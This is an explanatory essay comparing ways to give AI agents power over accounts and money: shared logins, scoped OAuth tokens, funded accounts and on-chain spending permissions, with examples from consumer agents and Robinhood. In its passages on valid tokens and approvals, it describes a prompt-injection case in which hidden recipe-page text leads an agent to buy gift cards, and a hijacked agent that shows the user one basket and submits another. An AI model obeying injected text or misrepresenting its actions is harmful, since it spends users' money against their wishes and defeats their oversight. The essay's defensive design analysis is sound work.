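# Custody or delegated credentials: how AI agents should be given power over accounts and money

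## Four ways to give an agent the power to act

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, websites or payment systems. It can fill a shopping basket, pay a bill, sell shares or change the address on an insurance policy. To do any of these, it needs power over something of value. It can borrow a person's existing access, or it can have its own funds, keys and permissions. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for. The operator is the company that runs the agent and offers it to users. The account provider is the bank, broker, shop or online service where the user has an account.

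A customer with $20,000 in a bank account might want an agent to spend up to $500 a week on household shopping but not to transfer money to relatives, make investments, or add a new phone number to the account. At the full allowance, the agent would spend $26,000 in a year, which is more than the balance. A weekly cap therefore limits how fast money can be lost, but someone still has to notice the losses.

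### Credentials

A credential is anything that proves to a system that a request is authorized. The most familiar is the password, a secret the user types to prove who they are, which normally allows everything the user can do in the account. Many account providers also ask for a second factor, such as a code on the user's phone.

A token is a string of data that an account provider issues after the user agrees, and that software presents in place of the password. A token can be limited to certain actions and resources, which are called its scope. For example, a token with scope only to read a calendar cannot be used to read the user's email. Most large web services issue such tokens under a standard named OAuth. Card networks also use the word "token" for a substitute card number.

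A private key is a long secret number that produces digital signatures. On a blockchain (a ledger that many computers maintain together), the network usually checks only for a valid signature, so whoever has the key can move the assets. Revocation means ending a credential or an authority before it expires. A user revokes a password by changing it, and an account provider can cancel a token. Nobody can cancel a simple private key, so an owner who fears that a thief has copied it must move the assets to a new key before the thief takes them.

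A sign-in cookie is a credential that is easy to overlook. When a person signs in to a website, the site stores this small file in the browser so that it need not ask for the password on every page. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* points out that the cookie is enough to enter the account without the password or the second factor. An agent with an open session therefore has most of the access the password would give it until the session ends, even if it never saw the password.

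### Owning, moving and being on the record

People often confuse three separate facts when they argue about agents: who owns an asset, who can move it, and who is recorded as having moved it. In a company, for example, the firm owns the payroll money, a clerk can move it, and the bank's log shows the clerk's user name. If the clerk borrows the finance director's login, the firm still owns the money and the clerk can still pay the staff, but the log wrongly shows that the director made the payment.

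The law has long distinguished two ways of managing property for someone else. A trustee holds title to the property. When a parent puts $20,000 in trust for a child, the trustee becomes the legal owner of the money, opens the account as trustee, and instructs the bank. The child has a claim on the trustee, who must use the money for the child's benefit. A representative holds only a power to act for the owner, usually granted through a power of attorney, a document that authorises one person to act for another in law. The person authorised, called the attorney-in-fact, need not be a lawyer. They can sign cheques on the owner's account, but the account stays in the owner's name. Because they sign as attorney-in-fact, the bank's papers show both people.

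The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If an attorney-in-fact goes bankrupt, the owner still holds the account. The law also protects trust money from a bankrupt trustee's own creditors, but someone has to show which money belongs to the trust, and that is hard if the trustee mixed it with other funds.

Software can fill neither role, because current law does not treat an AI agent as a person who can hold title or owe duties. An agent with "its own" funds controls a balance or a key, but some person or company owns the funds. The contrast still helps in working out what the people and companies around the agent have agreed to.

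### The four arrangements

| Arrangement | Where the assets sit | What the agent holds | What the account provider sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared login | In the user's own account | The user's password or open session | The user, signed in as usual |
| Scoped token | In the user's own account | A token limited to certain actions, amounts or dates | A request under a limited token, which can identify both user and agent |
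| Funded account | In a separate account or wallet, to which the user has moved a fixed sum | A card number, token or private key for that sum only | The user's bank sees a transfer out; the provider of the separate account sees the purchases |
| Pooled holding | With the operator, which holds many users' assets under its own name or keys | The operator's permission to spend from the pool | The user's bank sees a payment to the operator; the pool's provider sees only the operator |

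A shared login gives the agent access to the whole $20,000 and lets it do anything else the customer can do online, such as adding a payee or ordering a new card. The $500 weekly limit exists only as an instruction to the agent or a rule in the operator's software. This is impersonation, in which the agent acts with a user's credential and the system identifies only the user, not the agent. It is more like lending a neighbour a bank card and PIN than granting a power of attorney.

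A scoped token lets the bank or card network itself refuse any spending above the $500 weekly limit. If a thief copied the token and nobody noticed for four weeks, the loss would be $2,000. The token can also produce a better record. SC Media, a security trade publication, describes a log entry that names the agent, the person it acted for, and the exact operation on the exact account. An attorney-in-fact's signature does roughly the same on paper. But a scope can't always express what the customer meant. A payment system can check the amount, date and type of shop, so it could still approve a $480 games console from a supermarket when the customer wanted groceries.

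Shared logins and scoped tokens both leave the assets where they are. Both are delegated credentials in the broad sense, because they let an agent act on a user's account for the user. But people who argue for delegated credentials nearly always mean scoped tokens, and many of them think tokens should replace shared logins.

A funded account needs no such cooperation from the customer's bank. The customer moves $500 a week to a separate account or wallet, and the agent can spend only the balance. This limit holds even if the agent misreads its instructions or a fraudster takes it over, as long as the account cannot be overdrawn or automatically pull in more money. A customer who tires of weekly transfers and moves $2,000 at the start of the month quadruples the amount at risk. The separate account can be in the customer's name, so the customer can keep title to the money.

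A customer who pays into a pooled holding usually exchanges a claim on the bank for a claim on the operator. A customer with $20,000 in the bank who pays in $500 then has a $19,500 claim on the bank and a $500 claim on the operator. If 100,000 customers do the same, the operator has $50 million behind one set of credentials, and only its own ledger shows whose money is whose. The operator is a trustee only if the contract or the law makes it one; otherwise the customer may be an ordinary creditor if the operator fails. Outside records have the opposite fault to those of a shared login, because they identify the agent but not the customer it acted for. SC Media gives the example of a log that shows an agent's service account calling an expenses system, but not which user's expense prompted the call.

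Custody means holding someone else's assets or having the power to take possession of them. An operator with a pool plainly meets the first half of that definition. The second half may also cover an operator that stores a customer's bank password. That operator holds none of the $20,000, but it may well have the power to send all of it elsewhere.

### What Dots and Muse can do

Consumer agents in late 2026 mix these arrangements, sometimes within a single errand. Dots are OpenAI's always-on agents inside ChatGPT. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI launched them for Pro subscribers in September and extended them to the Plus plan on December 2. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request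 once the user approves.

A dot uses a shared login for websites that require an account. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the user approves a saved login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the site's cookies. The browser runs on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI says the AI model does not see the password when the login comes from the password manager 1Password, but hiding the password does not limit what the dot can do while signed in.

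The narrowing comes from OpenAI's own rules, which Xcelcor quotes as requiring users to take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password. This does protect the customer with $20,000, but the bank does not enforce it and cannot check it. OpenAI seems to regard the shared login as second best. Its help page *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, which covers the same kind of remote browser in ChatGPT Work, advises users to prefer a connected app or plugin where one supports the task. Such connections usually use scoped tokens.

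Payment works differently from sign-in. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a wallet in November, built with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, that lets a dot pay without access to the user's card details. Pogorelec (2026) set out the steps in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number*. The user registers a card once. Before each purchase, the user must check the basket, the price and the card to be charged, then confirm with a face scan, a fingerprint or something similar. The card network then issues a substitute number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge lands on the real card. Despite its name, Wallet is a scoped token rather than a funded account, because no money moves until the purchase.

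It also does not yet offer the standing allowance needed in the household case, so a customer whose agent places four grocery orders a week must approve each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*, reported that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over to the agent entirely, within limits on spending, categories or periods. The wording and enforcement of those limits will then matter much more than they do while a person checks every basket.

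ChatGPT's link to bank accounts is narrower still. It runs through Plaid, a company that connects apps to financial accounts, and can read balances and transactions but not move money, according to the news report *OpenAI Lets US Users Plug ChatGPT Into Bank Accounts*. An agent with that link could warn the customer that the shopping budget is running low but could not buy the shopping.

Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, follows much the same pattern. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) noted that it can order groceries online, so the household case is close to its ordinary use. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes a dedicated virtual computer for each user, with secure storage for credentials that Muse can use without seeing them. If a user types a password into Muse's browser, that is a shared login. For connected services such as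 email, users choose whether Muse may only read or may also send, which is a simple form of scope. To pay, Muse can use Link, a wallet from the payments company Stripe, which hides the real card details by generating a card number for one purchase. This is closest to a scoped token, limited to a single use. Muse asks the user before it buys anything, and Meta says users get a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do.

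So a customer who sends either agent to buy groceries may use two arrangements at once, a shared login at the grocer and a scoped token for payment. None of the features above gives the agent a balance to spend freely; a user who wants that would have to use an agent wallet from another company. Some customers give agents more access than the operators intend. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported in October 2026 that major US banks were detecting agents inside customers' accounts, in many cases because customers had shared a username or password against the bank's terms, and some banks have begun to block them.

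There are three positions on what should replace this mixture. Supporters of delegated credentials want assets to stay in the user's account and agents to carry limited, revocable tokens. Others would give agents their own funds and authority, so that a fixed balance limits the damage. Many banks hold that an agent may prepare a transaction but that the institution and the customer should complete it. The three groups disagree about what counts as custody, who bears losses, how a user withdraws authority, how investigators trace an action, and what conclusions the record of failures supports.

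## The case for delegated credentials

Most people who argue for delegated credentials work on sign-in systems, and they think existing technology solves much of the problem. A user can let a calendar app read flight times from an airline account without giving the app the airline password. Supporters want agents to work the same way. The customer with $20,000 keeps the money in the same bank account, and the agent owns nothing. It acts under a limited grant, and every request it sends identifies both the customer and the agent.

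South, Marro and colleagues (2025) set out this view early and in full in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They wanted a bank or shop to be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person has permitted the action. They then presented the argument at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in *Position* (2025). In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used sign-in standard, South (2025) called for delegated authority to replace impersonation altogether.

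The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is now considering the details. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposed that agents use existing standards instead of new ones. Its authors work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, some of which sell identity systems and would gain if the proposal were widely adopted. According to the draft's record, an IETF working group has since adopted it and replaced it with its own version, which is still a non-binding working document.

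The main argument for delegated credentials is that ordinary software, rather than the model, enforces the agent's limits. South and colleagues give the example of an agent that books a flight. The user could paste a card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to stay within a budget, but that limit would hold only if the model obeyed. An attacker might defeat it with prompt injection, which means planting text in a web page or email that the model mistakes for an instruction. South and colleagues would instead have the booking service store the card and refuse any charge above the limit, so fooling the model wouldn't change the limit.

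They also want the service to be told what the agent can't do. In one hypothetical case, an agent signs in to a medical portal with a doctor's ordinary login. The portal gives it the whole record, including a specialist's video assessment that the agent cannot process, and the agent suggests a diagnosis from the text alone. It adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had been told that the agent could only read text, it could have requested human review of the video.

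Agency law is another reason to use delegated credentials. A court can hold someone to a deal their representative had no permission to make, if a reasonable outsider would have thought the representative had permission. South and colleagues argue that a verifiable grant of authority would let a shop check what an agent is allowed to do and rely less on appearances.

An agent needs an identity even if it owns nothing. In these proposals it has its own credential, like a staff badge, that proves which agent it is. Kasselman and colleagues also provide for agents that act on their own behalf rather than a user's. The same technology could therefore serve an agent with its own budget, so choosing OAuth doesn't by itself settle whether the agent should hold the money.

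### From consent to payment

OAuth divides the account provider's work between two services. The authorization server signs users in and issues tokens. The resource server holds whatever the agent wants to reach, which in the household case is the bank's payment service. If the bank supported such a grant, it would go like this:

1. The agent sends the customer's browser to the bank's authorization server, with a request that identifies the agent's software and the permission it wants. The agent also makes up a secret and sends a scrambled version of it.
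2. The customer signs in on the bank's own page, so the password never reaches the agent.
3. The bank shows the customer what the agent is asking for, and the customer approves or refuses.
4. If the customer approves, the bank sends the browser back to the agent with a short code. The code cannot pay for anything.
5. The agent sends the code directly to the bank, proves its own identity and reveals the secret from step 1. The bank checks that the secret matches the scrambled version, then issues an access token. A thief who copied the code on its way through the browser could not redeem it without the secret.
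6. The agent attaches the access token to each payment request. The payment service checks the token, then makes the payment or refuses it.

Access tokens often expire within minutes or hours, so the bank may also issue a refresh token. The agent can exchange it for new access tokens without asking the customer to approve access again. An agent could then order groceries on Thursday under consent the customer gave on Monday. South and colleagues note that OAuth's designers wanted access to continue while the user was offline. This suits agents well, but a careless approval can remain in force after the task it was meant for is done.

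### Two names in one token

A limited token does not necessarily show that an agent was involved. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. Under delegation, unlike impersonation, the agent keeps its own identity, and everyone understands that it is acting for the user.

The crudest way for an agent to impersonate a customer is to use their password, but an agent can also do it with a token. It might buy groceries with a single-use token for $50 and still leave a log that makes it look as if the customer bought them themselves. Supporters of delegation want tokens that are narrow and also identify the agent.

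Token exchange is one way to get them. The software asking for the new token sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the user, and an actor token, which represents the agent. The server checks both and can return a single token that identifies both parties. A simplified one for the household agent might contain this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.bank.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.bank.example",
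  "sub": "customer-4821",
  "act": {
    "iss": "https://operator.example",
    "sub": "household-agent-77"
  },
  "client_id": "operator-app",
  "scope": "shopping.pay",
  "exp": 1796472300
}
```

The first line names the issuer, the bank, and "aud" names the service where the token works. The "sub" field, short for subject, identifies the customer. The "act" field, short for actor, identifies the agent and the company that assigned the agent's identifier. The last line gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The bank signs the whole token so its payment service can detect any change.

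The "act" field lets the bank log that household agent 77 paid on behalf of customer 4821. If the bank left out both that field and the "client_id" line, the token would still work, but the log would show only that customer 4821 had paid.

Engineers disagree about which field should identify the agent. Kasselman and colleagues use "client_id", which many OAuth systems already fill in. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, objects that one client registration can cover many agents. A customer's shopping and tax agents, if they came from the same operator, might share a "client_id", and the bank could not tell which had made a payment. McGuinness would therefore identify the agent in "act", as above. This gives an investigator more information, but every service along the way would have to support the field. His draft was an individual proposal, and its April 2026 version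 expired in November.

South and colleagues go further and propose three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary sign-in. The second identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limits. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two. Like a power of attorney, it records who authorized whom, to do what, and until when. The user's signature would be better evidence of consent than a bank's record of a click, but users would need signing keys and somewhere safe to keep them.

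### Where a token works and how much it allows

Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them. If an agent sent its bank token to a dishonest recipe site, the site could try to use it at the bank. OAuth limits this danger through audience restriction, using a standard called RFC 8707. The agent states which service it wants the token for, the authorization server records that service in the token, and every other service must refuse the token. A token for the recipe site then won't work at the bank. This doesn't help if someone steals the bank token, so FAPI, a stricter version of OAuth for finance, also ties each token to a key that the agent holds.

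Using one token for several services undoes some of the benefit. Jones and colleagues point out that a token with several scopes and several targets grants every scope at every target. Suppose an agent needs to pay from a checking account and read the balance of a savings account. If it requests "read" and "pay" for both accounts in a single token, it gets four permissions, including one to pay from savings. Requesting a separate token for each account would avoid this.

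An ordinary scope is just a word or short phrase, such as "shopping.pay", and has no standard place for an amount. The extension known as RFC 9396 lets the agent request a structured permission instead. The $500 weekly limit could look like this:

```json
"authorization_details": [
  {
    "type": "household_shopping",
    "locations": ["https://payments.bank.example"],
    "actions": ["pay"],
    "identifier": "checking-account-1",
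    "merchant_categories": ["5411"],
    "limit": {
      "amount": "500.00",
      "currency": "USD",
      "period": "calendar_week"
    }
  }
]
```

The number 5411 is the card networks' code for grocery stores and supermarkets. The permission does not cover transfers, investments or phone numbers, so the agent may not act on any of them. The standard supplies the general format, but each bank has to define what "household_shopping" means and which fields go with it. The shop category and limit fields are invented for this example.

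The definition of "week" affects how much the agent can spend. With a calendar week that starts on Monday, it could spend $500 on Sunday and another $500 the next day. A rolling seven-day period would prevent that. The bank also has to keep a running total, because the token cannot track spending. If two $300 orders arrive at the same moment and the bank checks each against a total of zero, it may approve both and let the agent spend $600. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a system that reserves part of the allowance before issuing a single-use credential for the payment. The first order would reserve $300, and the second would fail because only $200 was left.

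### Keeping credentials away from the model

A vault is software that stores a credential and uses it for the agent without showing it to the language model. If the model outputs an order for milk and bread, the agent's ordinary code passes the order to the vault, which adds the credential and sends the request to the shop. The model receives only the result. Kasselman and colleagues require this separation because prompt injection could otherwise lead the model to reveal a credential. OpenAI's arrangement with 1Password and Meta's storage for Muse follow the same principle.

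As with a dot's saved logins, hiding a credential does not narrow it, so other software still has to check each request.

A gateway can do that checking for systems too old to accept agent tokens. In the design South describes for the OpenID Foundation, the agent presents a token that identifies both parties, and the gateway checks it and swaps it for the simple key the old system requires. A company could then limit an agent's use of its accounting software without replacing the software. The old system's log would still show only the key, so the gateway has to keep the full record. Whoever runs the gateway also controls a powerful credential, which may itself count as custody.

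### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. A grocer, for example, can run an MCP server that lets agents search its stock and place orders. MCP's current authorization rules, set out in *Authorization* (2026), date from July 28.

Authorization is optional under these rules, so a server can follow the protocol without checking anyone's permission. Services that support it over the web should use OAuth. Programs that run on the user's computer should take credentials from their local environment, which can mean a fixed key in a settings file. Kasselman and colleagues advise against fixed keys for agents, because they usually last a long time and don't identify who is using them.

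For services that use the OAuth rules, the agent must state which server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens meant for any other. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also requires the agent to use the secret from step 1 of the grant, and forbids servers from passing on tokens they receive. If the grocer's server needs to charge a payment company, it must therefore get a separate token.

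The rules about breadth are less strict. Under the protocol, agents should request only the permissions they need, and the server should tell them which ones to request. If it does not, the agent should request every permission on the server's published list. That list is meant to be short, but each server's developer writes it.

Permissions also build up during a task. When a server refuses a request because the token is too narrow, the agent should ask for a new token that combines the old permissions with the missing ones. An agent that starts by reading prices and later needs to fill a basket and pay will end up with a token for all three. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents this as one of several clarifications of familiar OAuth practice. Combining permissions saves the user from repeated sign-ins, but the process doesn't remove any of them when the agent has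 finished paying.

### Permissions and tasks

Permissions mostly describe resources, such as an account, a folder or a payment service, rather than tasks such as "buy this week's groceries". South and colleagues accept that formal rules handle resources much better than open-ended tasks. They recommend strict limits on resources, with written instructions to guide the agent within them, but those limits would still allow the purchase of the $480 games console.

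Their main suggestion for narrowing the gap is to let a language model draft the rules. A user might write that an agent may use the folders for one project but not the financial ones. The model turns this into a formal policy, and the user corrects and approves it. South and colleagues acknowledge that users may miss a subtle mistake, that long policies are hard to review, and that an attacker could target the translation.

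Other proposals add checks as the agent works. Kasselman and colleagues worry that someone could find an access token in a log and use it to make a new, larger payment. They suggest that a service exchange the access token for a transaction token, fixed to one amount and one set of details, before passing a request around its own systems. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes Bounded Agents, a system that also keeps a session history so it can reject forbidden combinations of actions. For example, it might allow an agent to read a bank statement or send an email, but not to do one after the other.

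There is little evidence about how well any of this works. South and colleagues left testing their translation step to later work. Neither they nor Kasselman and colleagues measured how often agents have permissions their tasks don't need, or how much money narrower tokens would save. We can be fairly confident that a properly enforced $500 limit is safer than access to $20,000, but much less confident that ordinary users, or the developers who write permission lists, will choose limits that tight.

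### Approval by reflex

A customer who has to approve four grocery orders a week will get 208 requests a year from one agent, and people who get that many tend to stop reading them. South and colleagues call this prompt fatigue, and the OpenID Foundation paper predicts that it will get much worse as agents multiply. In the paper's example, a marketing analyst tells an agent to move an advertising budget to wherever it will get the most clicks. The agent makes hundreds of changes within seconds, and nobody could sensibly approve each one.

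In that paper, South proposes asking the user for approval less often. The user could set a policy in advance, such as a budget, and let software enforce it. Or the user could approve a goal, such as booking travel to a conference, which the system would translate into narrow permissions. Routine actions would then go through automatically, while unusual ones would trigger a request on the user's phone.

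Kasselman and colleagues add that clicking "yes" in the agent's own window is not enough. The authorization server must receive the approval, for instance through the bank's app. This seems right for payments, because a hijacked agent could show the customer one basket and submit another. They concede that the existing standard for requesting approval on a customer's phone doesn't fit well when an agent needs confirmation halfway through a job.

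Customers who receive fewer approval requests will probably pay more attention to each one, but each request also covers more. A customer who absent-mindedly approves a weekly grocery policy has approved every later order that fits it, while the same mistake with a single order risks only the price of that order.

### Agents that pass work to other agents

The household agent might ask a meal-planning agent to choose and order the food. OAuth was developed for a simpler arrangement, in which a user gives one application access to one service. The OpenID Foundation paper finds that OAuth works well when one organization controls all the systems, but less well when a request crosses between organizations or an agent runs for long periods without the user.

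The usual reply is to narrow the token at each step. The household agent has $500 a week. It could give the meal planner a token for one order of up to $120, and the meal planner could give a price-checking agent a token that reads prices and cannot pay at all. The meal planner's token would keep the customer in the "sub" field and record the chain in nested "act" fields:

```json
"sub": "customer-4821",
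"act": {
  "sub": "meal-planner-12",
  "act": { "sub": "household-agent-77" }
}
```

The outer "act" field identifies the agent making the request, and the inner one identifies the agent that passed on the work. McGuinness describes a similar chain for a business trip, in which the traveler remains the subject while the actor changes from her agent to the booking company's tool.

There are two main ways to produce the narrower tokens. With token exchange, the agent asks an authorization server for each new one, which keeps control in one place but adds a delay. With newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent can add restrictions itself, and cryptography prevents the next agent from removing them. These tokens are harder to cancel once they have spread.

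Both methods can stop the meal planner from spending more than $120. But someone still has to choose that limit, and the survey notes that the choice may fall to a language model. If the household agent misjudges the job and passes on the full $500, the cryptography will enforce that limit instead. The OpenID Foundation paper also reports no known popular protocol for an agent that serves several people at once. Two parents and a teenager who share a household agent would probably want different permissions, and OAuth has no settled way to combine them.

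### Valid tokens and unwanted payments

Suppose a recipe page contains hidden instructions for the agent to buy $400 of gift cards from a supermarket, and the agent buys them even though the customer didn't want them. Its token is genuine, the amount is under the limit, the shop is in the right category, and the log correctly identifies the customer and the agent.

South and colleagues can fairly reply that the permission has limited the damage. Someone who tricks this agent can take $500 a week, but can't reach the rest of the account or change the customer's phone number. Many households could tolerate that risk, at least if they noticed the theft quickly. A spending limit gives less protection to a company whose agent needs a limit of $500,000 to do its job.

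Some designs therefore check each purchase as well as the standing permission. *Provable Authority* would require current evidence of the agent's authority every time, and Google's payment protocol attaches a signed record of what the user approved. These checks work best when the approval was specific, because an approval that gives the agent more freedom shows less about whether the customer wanted a particular purchase. Gift cards would stand out if the customer had approved a list of 12 items, but software has little to compare them with if the customer approved "household shopping".

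### Services that do not issue tokens

All of this depends on the account provider. A bank has to offer a token for payments and set and enforce its limits, and the customer can't make it do so. Where no suitable token exists, an agent can still open a browser and sign in as the user. The OpenID Foundation paper says such agents bypass OAuth's controls because they work through pages meant for people. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would let an agent's operator identify itself to websites, which might help legitimate agents get past bot blockers, but it would not limit what an agent could do once inside the account.

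Delegated credentials would cause some inconvenience even if providers were willing to support them. South and colleagues expect users to sign in separately to each service an agent needs, much as people do when setting up a new email program. The company that handles those sign-ins could also track which services the agent visits and build a detailed picture of the user's life. South and colleagues suggest giving each service a different identifier for the same user, though this would make the system more complicated.

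## The case for agents that hold their own funds and authority

A customer with $20,000 whose bank won't issue tokens to agents can still put $500 in a separate account for the agent and keep the rest out of its reach. People who want agents to have their own funds like how simple this is. Because the agent can't spend more than the account holds, nobody has to write a permission that anticipates every mistake.

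Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect people to increasingly ask agents to buy, sell and use property. Because people will trust agents only up to a point, they expect most to look for a way to keep some assets separate from the rest.

Supporters have other reasons too. If only the agent uses an account, nobody has to work out whether the customer or the agent made a payment from it. The agent can also pay at any hour without waiting for someone to sign in, though a refresh token allows this too at services that issue one. And it can pay a service where the customer has no account, such as a website that charges one cent for a price comparison.

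People disagree about how much an agent should have of its own. Some companies give an agent its own identity and permissions but no money. Others let it spend from a funded account that a person or company owns. Under the most ambitious proposals, the agent would spend money that it or its operator owns.

### An agent with its own login

A company might give its invoicing agent its own user name, as it would a new clerk. The agent can read invoices and prepare payments, but a manager releases the payments, and the money stays in the company's accounts. The agent keeps working when the employee who set it up goes on leave or quits, whereas a token delegated by that employee would normally stop working once the company closed their account.

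An agent with its own login can be dangerous because it may have permissions that the person instructing it lacks. For example, an agent that prepares salary payments can open the payroll file. If an intern who can't open the file asks the agent what the finance director earns, the file server allows the request because the agent is authorized, and the intern gets the answer. Engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The company can solve it by making the agent present the intern's permissions as well as its own, but that means going back to delegation. A separate login therefore suits work for the whole company, such as matching invoices to payments overnight, better than it suits requests from individual employees.

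### Cards and sub-accounts

The simplest funded account is a prepaid card. The customer loads $500, and the agent enters the card number at the grocer's checkout. The card's issuer, usually a bank, compares the charge with the balance and approves or declines it. A sub-account at the customer's own bank works similarly, but that bank checks the balance.

The customer has to be careful about refills. If they add $500 every Monday and the agent spends only $350 a week, $1,500 will build up in ten weeks, and the next deposit will bring the balance to $2,000. Topping the card up to $500, instead of adding $500, keeps the balance within the limit the customer wanted.

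Companies often use virtual cards instead. An expense-management firm can issue a card number for each agent, with its own spending limit, permitted types of shop and expiry date, while all the cards draw on one company account. The finance team can cancel one card without affecting the other agents. Because no money moves to a separate balance, each card is a scoped token, and the company relies on the issuer to apply the right limit. Spending can also go slightly over a card's limit, for example when a grocer weighs the fruit after the issuer has approved the payment and the final charge is higher.

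### Wallets that keep the key from the agent

Agent wallets usually hold stablecoins, digital tokens designed to stay worth one dollar each. Giving the agent the wallet's private key would be dangerous, so many wallet makers keep the key in a separate signing service. Like a vault, the service hides the key from the model, but it also checks each payment against the customer's rules before signing.

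Some signing services keep the key in an enclave, a walled-off part of a processor whose contents even the people running the server shouldn't be able to read. An enclave can also produce a signed statement of which program it is running, so an outsider can check that the program controlling the key is the one that applies the $500 limit.

Other services split the key into shares on different machines, which sign together without ever reassembling the key. In a two-of-three arrangement, the operator, the wallet company and the customer might each have one share, and any two could sign. The operator and the wallet company would sign ordinary orders, and the wallet company would refuse to sign once the week's spending reached $500. If the operator went out of business, the customer and the wallet company could still recover the money. A thief who broke into the operator's systems would get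 only one share, which is not enough to sign. But any company that can sign without the customer may count as a custodian.

In both designs, the limit is a rule in the signing service. The blockchain has no record of it and would accept a $5,000 payment with a valid signature, so the customer depends on the wallet company to apply the rule correctly. Keeping only $500 in the wallet adds a second limit that would hold even if the first failed.

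### Session keys and spending permissions

A customer can also enforce the limit on the blockchain itself by using a smart-contract account, which is an account that a smart contract, a program running on the blockchain, controls. The customer's main key can do anything with the account, but the customer can authorize and give the agent a session key, which works only for certain purposes and for a limited time.

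A spending permission is a similar arrangement for payments. For the household agent, it would name the agent's address, the stablecoin, a limit of $500, a period of one week, and an end date. When the agent asks to pay $40, the program checks the agent's signature and the end date, works out which week it is, and adds $40 to that week's total. If the total would exceed $500, the payment fails. The computers that maintain the blockchain all run the same check, so the operator can't make an exception. They also process payments in order, so two payments requested at the same time can't together exceed the limit. A bank would have to build that safeguard itself.

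If the program applies its weekly limit to fixed weeks, it leaves the same gap as a bank's calendar weeks. It can restrict payments to approved addresses, but it can't check what the agent buys there. A bug could also expose the whole account, which may hold much more than $500.

With a spending permission, the money stays in the customer's account until the agent makes a payment. Some wallet makers emphasize this. They reject the idea that an agent should have custody of anything, and they call their products permissions, as in Coinbase's Spend Permissions and MetaMask's Advanced Permissions. By the definitions used here, these are scoped tokens that run on a blockchain. A customer who also wants a funded account can create a new smart-contract account, put $500 in it, and give the agent a permission for that account alone.

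### Paying without an account

Coinbase introduced x402 in 2025 as a way for software to pay for things over the web. Its name comes from 402, "Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers reserved in the 1990s but that few sites ever used. An agent buying grocery price data would go through these steps:

1. The agent requests the data.
2. The seller's server replies with code 402 and its terms, such as one cent in a particular stablecoin and the address to pay.
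3. The agent's wallet signs an authorization for that amount and address, with an expiry time and a one-time number that prevents reuse.
4. The agent repeats its request and attaches the authorization.
5. The server, or a payment company working for the seller, checks the signature and submits the payment to the blockchain.
6. The server sends the data.

The customer does not have to register with the seller or give it a card number. The signature also prevents the seller from taking more than the agreed cent. But x402 does not set a weekly budget, so the $500 limit has to come from the wallet's rules or its balance. At one cent each, $500 buys 50,000 requests, so an agent stuck in a loop making ten requests a second would spend it all in about 83 minutes.

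The basic x402 protocol has no refund process either. If the data turn out to be worthless, the customer can't dispute the charge as they could with a credit card. Someone might accept that risk for a cent but not for a week's groceries. A supermarket also needs a delivery address and usually wants the customer to have an account, so x402 seems better suited to selling data and computing than food.

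### Robinhood's separate account

On May 27, Robinhood (2026), a US brokerage, began letting customers connect their own AI agents, including ChatGPT and Claude. To let an agent trade, the customer opens a dedicated account and deposits money in it. A customer with $20,000 at Robinhood could deposit $500, and the agent could not trade with the other $19,500.

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* describes the new account as one of the customer's own investing accounts. The agent controls what happens to the money, but the customer owns it and accepts all the risk. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten tools an agent can use for tasks such as checking prices and placing orders. None of them moves money between accounts, so the agent can't use them to refill its own balance.

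Robinhood restricts an agent's access to money more than its access to information. In its launch statement, Robinhood promised that an agent could reach only the funds in its dedicated account. But according to the overview, the agent can read the details of every Robinhood account the customer has, including account numbers, balances and past orders. This access is useful because an agent can't warn that a customer owns too much of one stock without seeing the whole portfolio, but it also gives an attacker more to steal through prompt injection. Robinhood also warns that once customers share data with an AI company, that company's terms apply instead of Robinhood's.

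The agent still needs a credential to reach its account. The setup instructions in ATL's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, written for a third-party agent platform, indicate that the connection uses OAuth. So Robinhood's customers get both a delegated credential, which determines where the agent can trade, and a funded account, whose balance limits how much the agent can lose.

That limit was firmest at launch, when agents could only buy stocks and sell those they had bought. The Information, a technology news site, has since reported that Robinhood added options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell at a fixed price, and planned to add cryptocurrency. Robinhood warns in its disclosures that some complex options strategies can lose more than the original investment. Whether a $500 deposit still limits the loss to $500 depends on which strategies Robinhood allows agents to use.

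Robinhood customers can let their agents trade without asking first. The company seems to have become more cautious, since a later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, describes approvals as on by default.

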